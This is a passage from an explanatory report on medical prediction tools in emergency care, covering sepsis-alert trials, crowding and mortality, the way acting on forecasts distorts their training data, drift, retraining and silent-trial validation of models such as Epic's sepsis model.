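Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk tracings, as would be expected if the warnings caused it. Their hazard ratio was 0.69, and Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts the absolute reduction at seven deaths per 100 patients. The researchers planned this analysis in advance, which makes it more convincing than an analysis of a subgroup chosen afterwards.

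It remains unclear why fewer people died. Patients with high-risk tracings got more intensive care when their doctors received warnings, and far fewer of them died of heart problems (0.2% compared with 2.4%). Each group had about 8,000 patients, of whom roughly 800 would have had high-risk tracings. Seven fewer deaths per 100 of these patients is about 56 fewer deaths, and the reduction in heart deaths accounts for only about 18 of them. Most of the prevented deaths must have had other causes, and it's less obvious how a warning based on a heart tracing would prevent those. The warning may have made doctors look again at patients who were deteriorating for any reason. Lin and colleagues say the mechanism needs further study.

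The reduction in heart deaths, more than 90%, is also suspiciously large. Most heart treatments achieve less, and the estimate is based on very few deaths. The confidence interval, from 0.01 to 0.56, includes much smaller effects.

The contrast with MARS-ED, in which doctors changed only one treatment plan after seeing a risk score, suggests that it matters how and when doctors receive a warning. The Taiwanese warning interrupted the doctor soon after the tracing and concerned only the patients at highest risk, whereas doctors in Maastricht saw a score for every patient after they had made a plan. The Taiwanese trial was also about 12 times as large, so it could detect effects that MARS-ED would have missed.

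No other trial appears to have repeated the result, and the model might not work as well elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that models predicting long-term outcomes from heart tracings lose 5% to 20% of their AUROC at other sites. One model correctly classified 75.8% of patients without the outcome at the hospital that developed it, but only 32.8% in a British research database. A hospital that kept the original threshold would have had far more false alarms. Many of the Taiwanese researchers may also profit if the algorithm is used outside the country's military hospitals, which is another reason for an independent trial.

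### What other trials of sepsis alerts found

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). One of the article's tables gives the ratio as 0.71, apparently by mistake, since that is the lower end of the interval.

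Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so they share the weaknesses of the San Diego study. Combining them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a shared bias. The results on deaths were fairly consistent across studies, but they would also be consistent if most hospitals had started to diagnose milder cases. The largest study, by Berger and colleagues, contributed about 30% of the patients and found that an alert led to more lactate tests but no fewer deaths.

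Many of the hospitals introduced treatment protocols, response teams or training along with the alert. Some of the alerts were not electronic, such as announcements over the department's loudspeakers. The risk ratio was 0.78 for electronic alerts and 0.86 for the others, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference is not evidence that software works better. In earlier meta-analyses, Zhang and colleagues found a 29% reduction in deaths across 36 studies, while Joshi and colleagues found no significant reduction across 16.

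The one randomised trial in the analysis tested a sepsis model made by Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes how Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran it at an emergency department in Cleveland in 2019. The model ran for all 598 patients, but staff saw its alerts for only 285. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others.

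That is an advantage for patients, but it does not show that fewer of them died. On this measure, going home two days earlier counts the same as living two days longer. The trial was also far too small to show whether deaths fell. If 14% of patients normally die, the average in the meta-analysis, a trial would need about 2,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 19% reduction. The result is still striking because the model did poorly when University of Michigan researchers checked its predictions. Even a mediocre model may help if it reminds staff to act.

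Other randomised trials have mixed results, and they mostly measured how quickly patients got treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Thai trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues that compared a machine-learning alert with usual care in one emergency department. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning it assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, by chance. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% without it.

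Scott and colleagues tested a septic-shock alert by introducing it at different sites in random order. With the alert, 39.0% of patients got early treatment, compared with 38.9% without it. The alert also had no material effect on the time to antibiotics or on how many patients went into shock.

Faster treatment may also go to people who don't need it. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a randomised trial, pagers alerted staff when they were about to miss a recommended step for a patient with suspected sepsis. More patients received the recommended care. But doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, and cultures often found no bacteria, so many of these patients may not have had a bacterial infection. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths.

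A much larger trial found fewer deaths, though on wards and without machine learning. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers in Saudi Arabia introduced a sepsis alert on 45 wards at randomly chosen times between 2019 and 2021, covering 60,000 adults. The alert used qSOFA, a simple rule that flags patients with at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported a 15% lower risk of death in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). However, infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, became more common.

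This trial makes it more believable that sepsis alerts can save lives, but they may not save as many in an emergency department. Ward nurses may check a stable patient only every few hours, so an alert can reveal something nobody has noticed, whereas emergency staff are already looking for serious illness in everyone who arrives. The trial also means that machine-learning models should have to do better than a free three-item rule. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports fewer deaths among ward patients with a machine-learning alert that automatically calls an emergency team, but the study found only an association and did not compare the model with a simple rule.

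A trial called SEPTIC-ED could show how well simple alerts work in emergency departments. It randomised 25,668 patients who met a rule based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells, according to its registry entry, Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*. The alert went to the nurse, to the doctor or other prescriber, to both or to neither, so the researchers can test whether it matters who gets it, which the San Diego team had to guess. Enrolment ran in New York from November 2023 to April 2024. The researchers have published the protocol, but apparently no results. The trial mainly tests whether patients get treatment sooner, so even a clear result may not settle whether fewer die.

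### The link between delay, crowding and death

Forecasts of waits and crowding do not identify individual patients who need treatment, so claims that they save lives depend on the link between delay and death. Good evidence supports this link.

Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, studied more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. After adjustment for age and other recorded differences, the death rate rose steadily with time spent in the department, from five hours after arrival. There was about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who moved to a ward six to eight hours after arrival instead of sooner.

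Some of this difference may exist because patients with complicated problems take longer to assess and are also more likely to die. But the most seriously ill patients often go to intensive care quickly, which would make short stays look more dangerous than they are. The estimate of one death in 82 could therefore be too high or too low.

In *Association between waiting times and short term mortality and hospital admission after departure from emergency department*, Guttmann and colleagues (2011) studied nearly 14 million visits in Ontario by patients who saw a doctor and went home. Complicated patients stay longer on any shift, so the study used the average stay of similar patients on the same shift instead of each patient's own length of stay. Whether a complicated patient arrives on a slow shift is mostly luck, so this measure reduces the bias from differences between patients.

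On shifts when the average stay was at least six hours, the odds of death within seven days were 79% higher for urgent patients and 71% higher for less urgent patients than on shifts when it was under an hour. The confidence intervals are wide (24% to 159% for urgent patients), and slow shifts may differ in other ways, such as being in winter or at hospitals with fewer staff. Patients who left without being seen did not have a higher risk of death or admission in the following week, so a drop in the number who leave is not in itself evidence that a forecast saves lives.

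*Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* (Eidstø and colleagues, 2023) covers about 103,000 visits in Finland by patients who were not critically ill. About 1% of patients died within ten days. Patients who arrived during the most crowded quarter of visits had 31% higher odds of death than those who arrived at the quietest times, or roughly three more deaths per 1,000 visits. The risk rose once occupancy passed about 90%, the level the Tampere researchers later used as the target for their crowding forecast.

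All three studies support efforts to reduce long stays and severe crowding, but none tested a forecast or any other way of shortening waits. If a hospital shortens the average stay by rushing examinations or sending people home too early, patients could be worse off.

### Why minutes saved cannot be turned into lives

The best evidence on admission forecasts is the 12-minute reduction in the median stay in Rochester. Combining that with the English death rates would not give a reliable estimate of lives saved, because the number depends almost entirely on which patients' stays became shorter.

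In the English data, the risk started to rise five hours after arrival, and patients who moved at six to eight hours had about one extra death in 82, or 1.2%. Taking seven hours as typical of that group, the risk rose by 1.2 percentage points over two hours, or 0.6 points an hour. If the whole of that rise is due to the delay,

deaths prevented = 0.006 × hours saved after the fifth hour

where the hours are added up over all patients. Now suppose a forecast shortens the stay of each of 1,000 admitted patients by 12 minutes, which saves 200 hours in total.

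| Assumption | Deaths prevented per 1,000 admitted patients |
|---|---|
| Each 12-minute saving counts as avoiding a stay of six to eight hours | 12 |
| Every patient would have stayed well over five hours | 1.2 |
| 300 patients would have stayed well over five hours, and the rest under five | 0.36 |
| Every patient would have stayed under five hours | 0 |

The first row is wrong because it counts each patient as having avoided a delay of hours after saving only minutes. The other three rows use the same average saving and death rates, but their results range from zero to 1.2 deaths. If delay itself accounts for only half of the link in the English data, those numbers halve. Applying them to all emergency visits, instead of admissions, would also exaggerate the benefit, because most patients go home and the English study did not include them.

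Researchers could hardly test such a claim directly. About 8.7% of the English patients died within 30 days. At that rate, a trial would need nearly ten million admitted patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting 0.36 fewer deaths per 1,000. A real benefit could therefore be too small to prove with a trial, but a hospital that advertises a number of lives saved is reporting an estimate that depends on its own assumptions.

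The median stay can also hide a benefit. Suppose a forecast changes nothing for 950 of the 1,000 patients, but helps the hospital find beds for the other 50, who leave after five hours instead of nine. This also saves 200 hours, all of them after the fifth hour, and by the same formula prevents 1.2 deaths, but the median stay may not change. A hospital that wants to know whether a forecast makes patients safer should therefore count how many patients stay longer than five, eight or 12 hours, and measure how far past those limits they stay.

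## How acting on a forecast changes the data it is judged by

Once staff act on a forecast, they change the outcome it predicted. If an alert leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the hospital's records cannot show what would have happened without the alert. The hospital then has trouble telling whether the model is still accurate, and a new model trained on those records may be worse than the old one.

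### An alert that works looks like a false alarm

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a calibrated model predicts a 20% risk of deterioration for 200 of them, and staff move those 200 to rooms with monitors. Without the move, 40 of them would deteriorate, but early treatment prevents 24 of those cases. The records then show 16 deteriorations after 200 alerts, or 8%, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.5. Its AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.66, although its predicted risks exactly matched the rates that would have occurred without the alerts.

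In 2019 Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success* that this is a general problem. The more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed the same while its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. The measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low. A hospital that relied on this measurement might switch off a tool that was saving people.

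### A pessimistic score can come true

The opposite happens when staff give less care to patients who are expected to do badly. Suppose a hospital has always sent two groups of very ill emergency patients, A and B, to intensive care, with 100 patients in each. A model correctly predicts that 60% of group A and 30% of group B will survive. Beds are short, so the hospital now admits patients to intensive care only if their predicted survival is above 40%.

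| | Survive with intensive care | Survive without it | Survive under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Group B | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Twenty more patients die, all in group B. But the model's AUROC for survival rises from 0.65 to 0.77, because the patients it scored low now die more often. Group B also had more to gain from the beds. If the hospital had only 100 beds and gave them all to group B, 80 of the 200 patients would have survived, compared with 70 under the new rule.

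*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates how acting on a forecast can reinforce it. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. When developers retrain the model, transplant patients' survival looks even worse because the hospital has been refusing them the machine.

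### When good discrimination hides harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still discriminate well. Their own example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so a hospital keeps the treatment for those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. Their survival gets worse, and the model ranks patients at least as well as before.

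The proof uses a simplified setting with two kinds of patient, one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient and the hospital gives it to those with the better predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall. Using the model is harmful if it leads the hospital to withhold the treatment from patients who would have benefited, or to give it to patients whom the treatment hurts. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a good validation study does not rule out harm.

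Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a change in AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Who is treated with the model | Who was treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
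| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Most emergency tools direct care to high-risk patients, as in the bottom two rows, where the same change in AUROC has opposite meanings. If a triage model's AUROC falls, nurses may have helped patients with high scores or neglected patients with low ones. A real department is somewhere between the two rows, because its nurses gave some patients more attention than others even before the model was introduced. A hospital therefore can't tell from the change in AUROC alone whether its patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm, and recommend a randomised trial for new tools.

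They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where the treatment has no effect. The proof applies to predictions of an outcome that staff are trying to change. Bed planners can use a forecast of admissions to prepare beds without altering who is admitted, so that forecast can be useful and stay calibrated.

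### Drift that has nothing to do with the model

A model can also become less accurate because the world changes. Researchers use the term data drift for a change in the patients who come, such as more elderly people arriving. Concept drift is a change in how patients' characteristics relate to the outcome, which happens if, for example, the hospital starts sending home people with pneumonia whom it used to admit.

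Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, measured how the pandemic affected a model in Southampton, England, that predicts at triage whether a patient will be admitted. They trained it on 40,309 pre-pandemic visits. Its AUROC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model produced more false alarms among patients who went home during the pandemic.

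Another common measure, average precision, rose during the pandemic instead. It reflects how many predicted admissions really happen. People with minor injuries were staying away, so a larger share of those who came needed admission, and this alone made a prediction of admission more likely to be right. The AUROC also showed no clear drop in the first few weeks, although the patients had already changed. Duckworth and colleagues suggest also tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions. For example, the contribution of breathing rate rose in March 2020. They found this by looking back, so it's unclear how often such tracking would cause false alarms in an ordinary winter.

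Slow drift can be just as hard to see. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a triage model on visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the training period, but the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

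In the 0.04 figure, days with too many predicted admissions apparently cancel out days with too few. It can't be the typical error on a single day, because with about 180 patients a day, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model with similar discrimination miss by about four beds. If the errors do cancel out this way, an error of 7.4 means the forecasts had become wrong in a consistent direction, which is worse for a bed planner than the same amount of random error.

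Retraining the model every three or six months cut this error to between four and four and a half beds and raised the AUROC to about 0.89. Retraining every six months worked as well as every three. The error still grew over the years, perhaps because each new version learned from all the earlier data, in which recent changes carried little weight.

### Why retraining can make things worse

Retraining worked in Perth partly because the researchers ran the model on old records, so its predictions had not affected any patient. In a hospital that acts on its forecasts, retraining can make the new model rate dangerous conditions as safe.

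In the example with monitors, 8% of the 200 high-risk patients deteriorated after staff began acting on the alerts. A model retrained on that year's records estimates the risk for such patients at 8%, below the 10% threshold. Staff stop monitoring them, 40 deteriorate, and the next version estimates the risk at 20% again. The hospital would protect these patients only every other year. If the developers instead pool all the years, starting with one from before the alerts, the estimate falls more slowly, but it still reaches 10% after five years of monitoring, and staff then stop monitoring these patients.

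Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved a more general version of this. In their model, staff do more for a patient as the score rises, and each new score learns only from the latest records. Let h(s) be the risk that remains after staff respond to a score of s. Each new score is then

new score = h(old score)

One score correctly predicts the risk that remains after staff respond to it. Successive scores settle at that value if the response is weak enough. If a small rise in the score near that value lowers the remaining risk by more than the rise itself, the scores instead end up alternating between two values.

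A risk score that settles at a stable value can still lead to poor treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, which prompts partial treatment that brings the risk down to 30%. The score is then perfectly accurate, but the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

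Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions. In one simulation, acting on a model's predictions prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classified as low-risk, fell from 44% to 27%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value.

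These losses come from neglect as well as successful treatment, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly judged to be safe would die after staff neglected them. If one patient in ten dies, treatment with the 5% success rate prevents four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, and the assumed neglect adds about four. Deaths among patients who looked safe are especially hard to predict, so they may explain much of the decline. A model might lose less accuracy in a hospital whose staff keep checking low-risk patients.

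Acting on one model's predictions can also make patient records less useful for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that helped prevent kidney injury, which meant that some patients who would have died from the injury's consequences survived. A new model trained on those records to predict death had a specificity of 54% to 58%, compared with 63% without the first model. A sepsis alert could have the same effect on a later model that predicts deaths among emergency patients.

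### What past waits teach a model

Recorded waits depend on how a department was staffed as well as on how many people came. A model like San Mateo's, in which the hour of the day served as a proxy for the number of nurses, has in effect learned the old rota. If the hospital adds a doctor on Monday evenings, the model will keep predicting the old waits until someone retrains it.

Acting on a forecast can also make later forecasts worse. Suppose a model predicts a three-hour wait, the manager calls in an extra doctor, and the wait turns out to be 90 minutes. If the records don't include the extra doctor, a model retrained on them predicts 90 minutes for the next similar evening. The manager then calls nobody in, and patients wait three hours. A posted wait that sends people to another hospital distorts the records similarly.

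Forecasts can also lead staff to accept past neglect as normal. Suppose patients who need an interpreter have waited three hours, while equally urgent patients have waited two. An accurate model predicts three hours for the first group. If staff investigate only waits that run well past the forecast, they will question a three-hour wait for most patients but not for those who need an interpreter. Those patients' waits stay long, so the next version of the model learns the same difference, and the problem does not show up in its measured error.

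Acting on a forecast can cause harm that the records don't show. Williams and colleagues counted patients as discharged if they left without being seen. If a tool like theirs influenced the queue, a patient with a low predicted chance of admission might wait so long that they gave up and went home. That prediction would then count as correct, even if the patient needed a bed.

### Keeping a group without alerts

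The most direct remedy is to hide the forecasts for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set. Their records show what happens under ordinary care, so the hospital can use them to check the old model and train a new one. If the hospital hides the forecasts completely at random, it can also compare outcomes between patients with hidden forecasts and the rest.

Patients in the holdout set go without the protection of the alerts. In the example, alerts prevent 24 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so withholding them from the 2,700 or so patients needed to check the calibration curve would lead to about 65 deteriorations that the hospital could have prevented. Ansari, Baur and Admon object that once staff rely on a tool, it becomes part of normal care, and withholding it puts patients at risk.

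Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that holding no one out can do more harm, because every patient then gets a score from a model that has drifted or been trained on altered records. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout set grows with the two-thirds power of the number of patients. If eight times as many patients share a model, the total harm is four times as large, so the harm per patient halves. This favours large hospital groups over a small hospital working alone.

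Their argument depends on the score being useful and on drift being large enough to matter. It is easiest to accept before anyone knows whether a tool helps. Contagion reported that 313 patients in the Cleveland trial of Epic's sepsis model received ordinary care without alerts, which had no proven benefit at the time. Even then, nurses may apply what they have learned from alerts to all patients, which would make the comparison less reliable.

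### Recording and modelling what staff did

An easier step is to record who saw each prediction and what they did next. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to track every patient whose care a prediction has affected. This takes staff time, and it isn't always clear whether a prediction changed care, since a doctor may have planned the treatment before the alert arrived. But the records can help show how much predictions have distorted the data. In MARS-ED, doctors almost never changed a plan after seeing the score, so their use of it can have had little effect on the outcomes it was judged by.

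Developers can't simply leave out the patients whom staff treated because of an alert. In the example, that would remove all 200 high-risk patients, and the new model would have no similar patients to learn from. Adding treatment as an input can also mislead the model. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, neither method fully restored accuracy.

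A better approach is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most models are developed from records in which some patients had already received the treatment. It's therefore often unclear whether a "20% risk" means the risk with or without treatment. In the intensive care example, a model that predicted survival both with and without a bed would show that a bed adds 10 percentage points to group A's chance of survival and 20 to group B's, so the hospital would see that its rule favoured the wrong patients.

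Ansari, Baur and Admon use a similar idea to correct a model's measured accuracy. For the share of alerts that are correct, their method amounts to

corrected share = observed share + cases prevented / number of alerts

In the example with monitors, the corrected share is 8% + 24/200 = 20%, the true figure. But nobody can count prevented cases, so the hospital has to estimate them from the number of extra patients treated and the effect of the treatment, here 200 patients and 12 percentage points each. If it assumed an effect of 6 points, the corrected share would be 14%, and it might wrongly conclude that the model had drifted.

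Estimating the effect properly requires a trial, or records that include every important reason why doctors treat some patients and not others. The correction also assumes that each patient gets only one prediction, which is not true of a sepsis model that updates every hour. It further assumes that the model influences staff only through alerts, which is not true of a triage tool that recommends a level for every patient.

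### Watching patients as well as accuracy

Hospitals can also track the outcomes they want the forecast to improve, such as deaths, long stays and late antibiotics, for all patients and for groups such as those who need an interpreter. This could reveal the harm in the intensive care example, where accuracy improved while 20 more people died. However, it has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison, and a lack of improvement may only mean that staff ignore the tool or have no effective treatment to offer.

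Delayed and biased outcome records also limit monitoring in practice, according to *Validation is not enough*. Deaths within 30 days, for example, take at least a month to count. Staff can see changes in the mix of patients, in missing data and in the number of alerts within days. These changes can't show whether anyone has been harmed, but they can prompt staff to review recent cases before the hospital retrains the model.

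## How a forecast is tested before clinical use

Hospitals can judge a forecast's accuracy most cleanly before anyone acts on it, because acting on it distorts the records. A full set of tests has five stages. Researchers first try the model on later patients from the same hospital, then on patients from another hospital, and then on current patients without showing staff the predictions. Next, they run a small supervised trial in which staff see the predictions, followed by a randomised trial or stepped rollout. Each stage can catch failures that the earlier ones miss, but only the last can give good evidence that patients benefit.

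### Later patients from the same hospital

Developers often divide old records at random, fit the model to about 80% of them and test it on the rest. This exposes a model that has merely learned chance patterns in its training data. But both parts come from the same months, so the test can't show whether the model will still work next year. Temporal validation is stricter because it tests the model only on patients who came after the training period. It can reveal the effects of a new triage form, a change in admission policy or a different mix of patients.

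Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, tested COMPOSER, the sepsis model later used in San Diego, in two ways. The AUROC was 0.945 on a random fifth of emergency patients at the first hospital. A version trained on patients from January 2016 to March 2019 had an AUROC of 0.940 on emergency patients from August 2019 to February 2020. The AUROC was almost as high on the later patients, but the test period ended just before the pandemic and included no large change.

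### Patients from another hospital

A model can pass both tests by relying on local habits. For example, if doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they are worried about a patient, a model trained there may learn that the order itself is a sign of danger. At a hospital that tests everyone with a fever, the order means much less. External validation, which tests a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, can reveal this problem.

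COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, ranked emergency patients by risk almost as well at a second hospital as at the first, with an AUROC of 0.938. But only 13.4% of its alarms there were correct, compared with 20.1% at the first hospital. The published error rates imply that sepsis was about half as common at the second hospital, so the model raised more false alarms for each case it found. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have planned for too few false alarms.

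A model that passes external validation at one hospital may still fail at another. These tests also usually rely on stored records, which may contain information that staff did not have when they needed the prediction.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

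Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 (12%) had sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis patients. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whom an alert might have helped.

Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded predictions made after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition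 wasn't the one that matters to patients. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a harder test, and the study can't separate their effects.

Later studies of the same model show how much the definition matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The lowest comes from a study that counted only predictions made before treatment began, and the highest from one that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models, including those that predict outcomes other than sepsis, generally had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than the company had reported.

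### Running silently on live patients

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Since nobody acted on the predictions, the outcomes reflect ordinary care.

A silent trial can catch inputs that arrive too late. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which older emergency patients will fall in the next six months. The research version used about 725 inputs, including diagnosis codes. The team had assumed that doctors entered the codes during the visit, but professional coders added most of them days later. In the old records the codes looked like part of the visit, so the model could use them in tests on those records but would have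 lacked most of them in real use.

This team found the mistake while planning the live version, replaced the codes with the patient's main complaint, and eventually cut the model to 15 inputs. The AUROC was 0.69 on the hospital's own reporting database, compared with 0.72 for the same type of model in the research data. A silent trial can find such mistakes systematically if the hospital stores each live prediction and recalculates it from the records a month later. If the two predictions differ, somebody added or changed an input after the model needed it.

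Some failures are purely technical. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on old images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had first suspected that the model did worse because the new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side, but adjusting for this hardly helped. A model that uses only numbers could also fail if a new monitor recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

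Silent trials can also reveal that developers tested a model on the wrong patients. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models silently at Stanford and found that the models' live performance differed from estimates based on old records. They warn that developers sometimes exclude patients for reasons that become known only after the prediction. Many studies of predicted waits do this by dropping patients who left without being seen, even though triage staff do not yet know who will leave.

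Some silent trials find no faults. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial of a model that predicts whether a child's hospital stay will be short or long. The model was right 78% of the time, in line with earlier tests.

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found "huge variations" in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. Even a well-run trial can't show whether staff will understand a prediction, believe it or have time to act on it.

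### The second Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital retrains on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and evaluated it on 198,494 visits using three definitions of sepsis.

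| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.63 in Michigan, but false alarms are still a problem. At a threshold that balanced false alarms against missed cases, the model caught 82% of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had it. The scores were also poorly calibrated.

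The overall AUROC makes the model look more useful for very ill patients than it is. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to rank below the other patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. It was 0.95 at triage level 4 but 0.74 at level 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions directly across 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. These systems had switched to the second version but kept the first running in the background.

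| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model can't make a reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In Michigan, where the share was highest, counting them as missed lowers the proportion caught from 60% to 42%.

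Staff saw the second version's alerts in this study, so it was not silent. As in San Diego, the alerts may have affected which patients counted as having sepsis. However, the number of cases did not rise after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The silent trial in Massachusetts avoided this problem. Neither study tested whether patients did better.

### Estimating a benefit from old records

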